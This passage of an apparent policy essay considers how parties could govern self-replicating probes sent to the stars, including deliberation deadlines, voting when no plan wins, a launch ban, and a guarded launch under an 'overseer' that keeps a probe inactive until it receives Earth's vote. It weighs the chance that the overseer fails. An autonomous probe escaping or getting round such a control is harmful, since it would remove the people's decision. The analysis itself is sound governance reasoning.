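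Experts can judge whether a probe obeys a stop order or whether a test for consciousness works, but they have no special authority on whether the galaxy should be full of people. It is therefore reasonable to require an expert finding before a vote, but not to let the finding replace the vote. The expert panel needs a deadline, or a few members could block the vote by repeatedly asking for more studies.

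### When no plan wins

The parties also need to know when they have finished deliberating. They could stop when opinion settles, for instance when three votes held five years apart give nearly the same result. This would avoid ending the discussion while people were still changing their minds. But a few parties could prolong it by switching sides on purpose. A final date would limit this delay, and the parties could bring it forward if opinion settled early. Opinions can also settle because people are bored or have altered themselves.

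By year fifty, there may still be no majority for any option. Suppose forty parties want to leave the stars alone, thirty-five want to fill them, and twenty-five want to divide them equally. If the ban expires, whoever can launch fastest gets their way, and if it continues, the forty who want to leave the stars alone get theirs. Either way, the side that benefits has no reason to compromise.

The parties could weaken this incentive by agreeing that if no plan wins, the ban lasts one more year and they then choose between the two leading plans. They could also settle each question as it became ready, starting with the Moon, so that a deadlock over distant galaxies would not delay the others.

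### Two designs for Party 7

Under the first complete design, the parties ban anything that can copy itself from leaving the solar system. Inspectors check each craft before departure, and anyone may send probes that only observe. The parties vote every ten years on whether to renew the ban, which ends only if two votes a year apart both fail to produce a majority for renewal. In year fifty the parties choose a plan, with a run-off a year later if no plan wins.

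Party 7 launches a camera in year three. It passes the nearest star in about year forty-five, and its pictures reach Earth in about year forty-nine, just before the vote in year fifty. If the parties choose settlement, Party 7's first replicating probe arrives in about year ninety-two, forty-seven years later than Party 7 wanted. If they choose to leave the stars alone, nobody will have touched them. The design fails if Party 7 hides a launch site, or if fifty parties tire of waiting and let the ban lapse in the second or third decade.

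The second design permits a guarded launch. The parties spend seven years building and testing an overseer, and Party 7's replicating probe leaves with it in year ten. Forethought's code alone would let the probe start mining when it arrived, so the parties add a rule that it must stay inactive until it receives the result of the vote. The probe arrives in about year fifty-two, and the result reaches it in about year fifty-four. It then either starts building or shuts down for good. If the parties are still deadlocked or no message comes, it stays inactive. It would therefore not insure humanity against extinction, but a probe that activated whenever it stopped receiving signals from Earth could also start building because its receiver had broken.

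If the parties vote for settlement, it starts about thirty-eight years sooner under the second design. That gain is worth very little in a galaxy that will last for billions of years, and getting it means risking a faulty overseer, so the ban is better on these grounds.

But the parties may not be able to rely on a ban. Suppose Party 7 has a 10 per cent chance of secretly launching an unguarded probe under the first design, and offering it a guarded launch would reduce this to 2 per cent. If the overseer had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the total risk under the second design would be about 7 per cent, lower than under the first. If that chance were 10 per cent, the total would be about 12 per cent, and the parties should keep the ban and spend the money on better inspectors.
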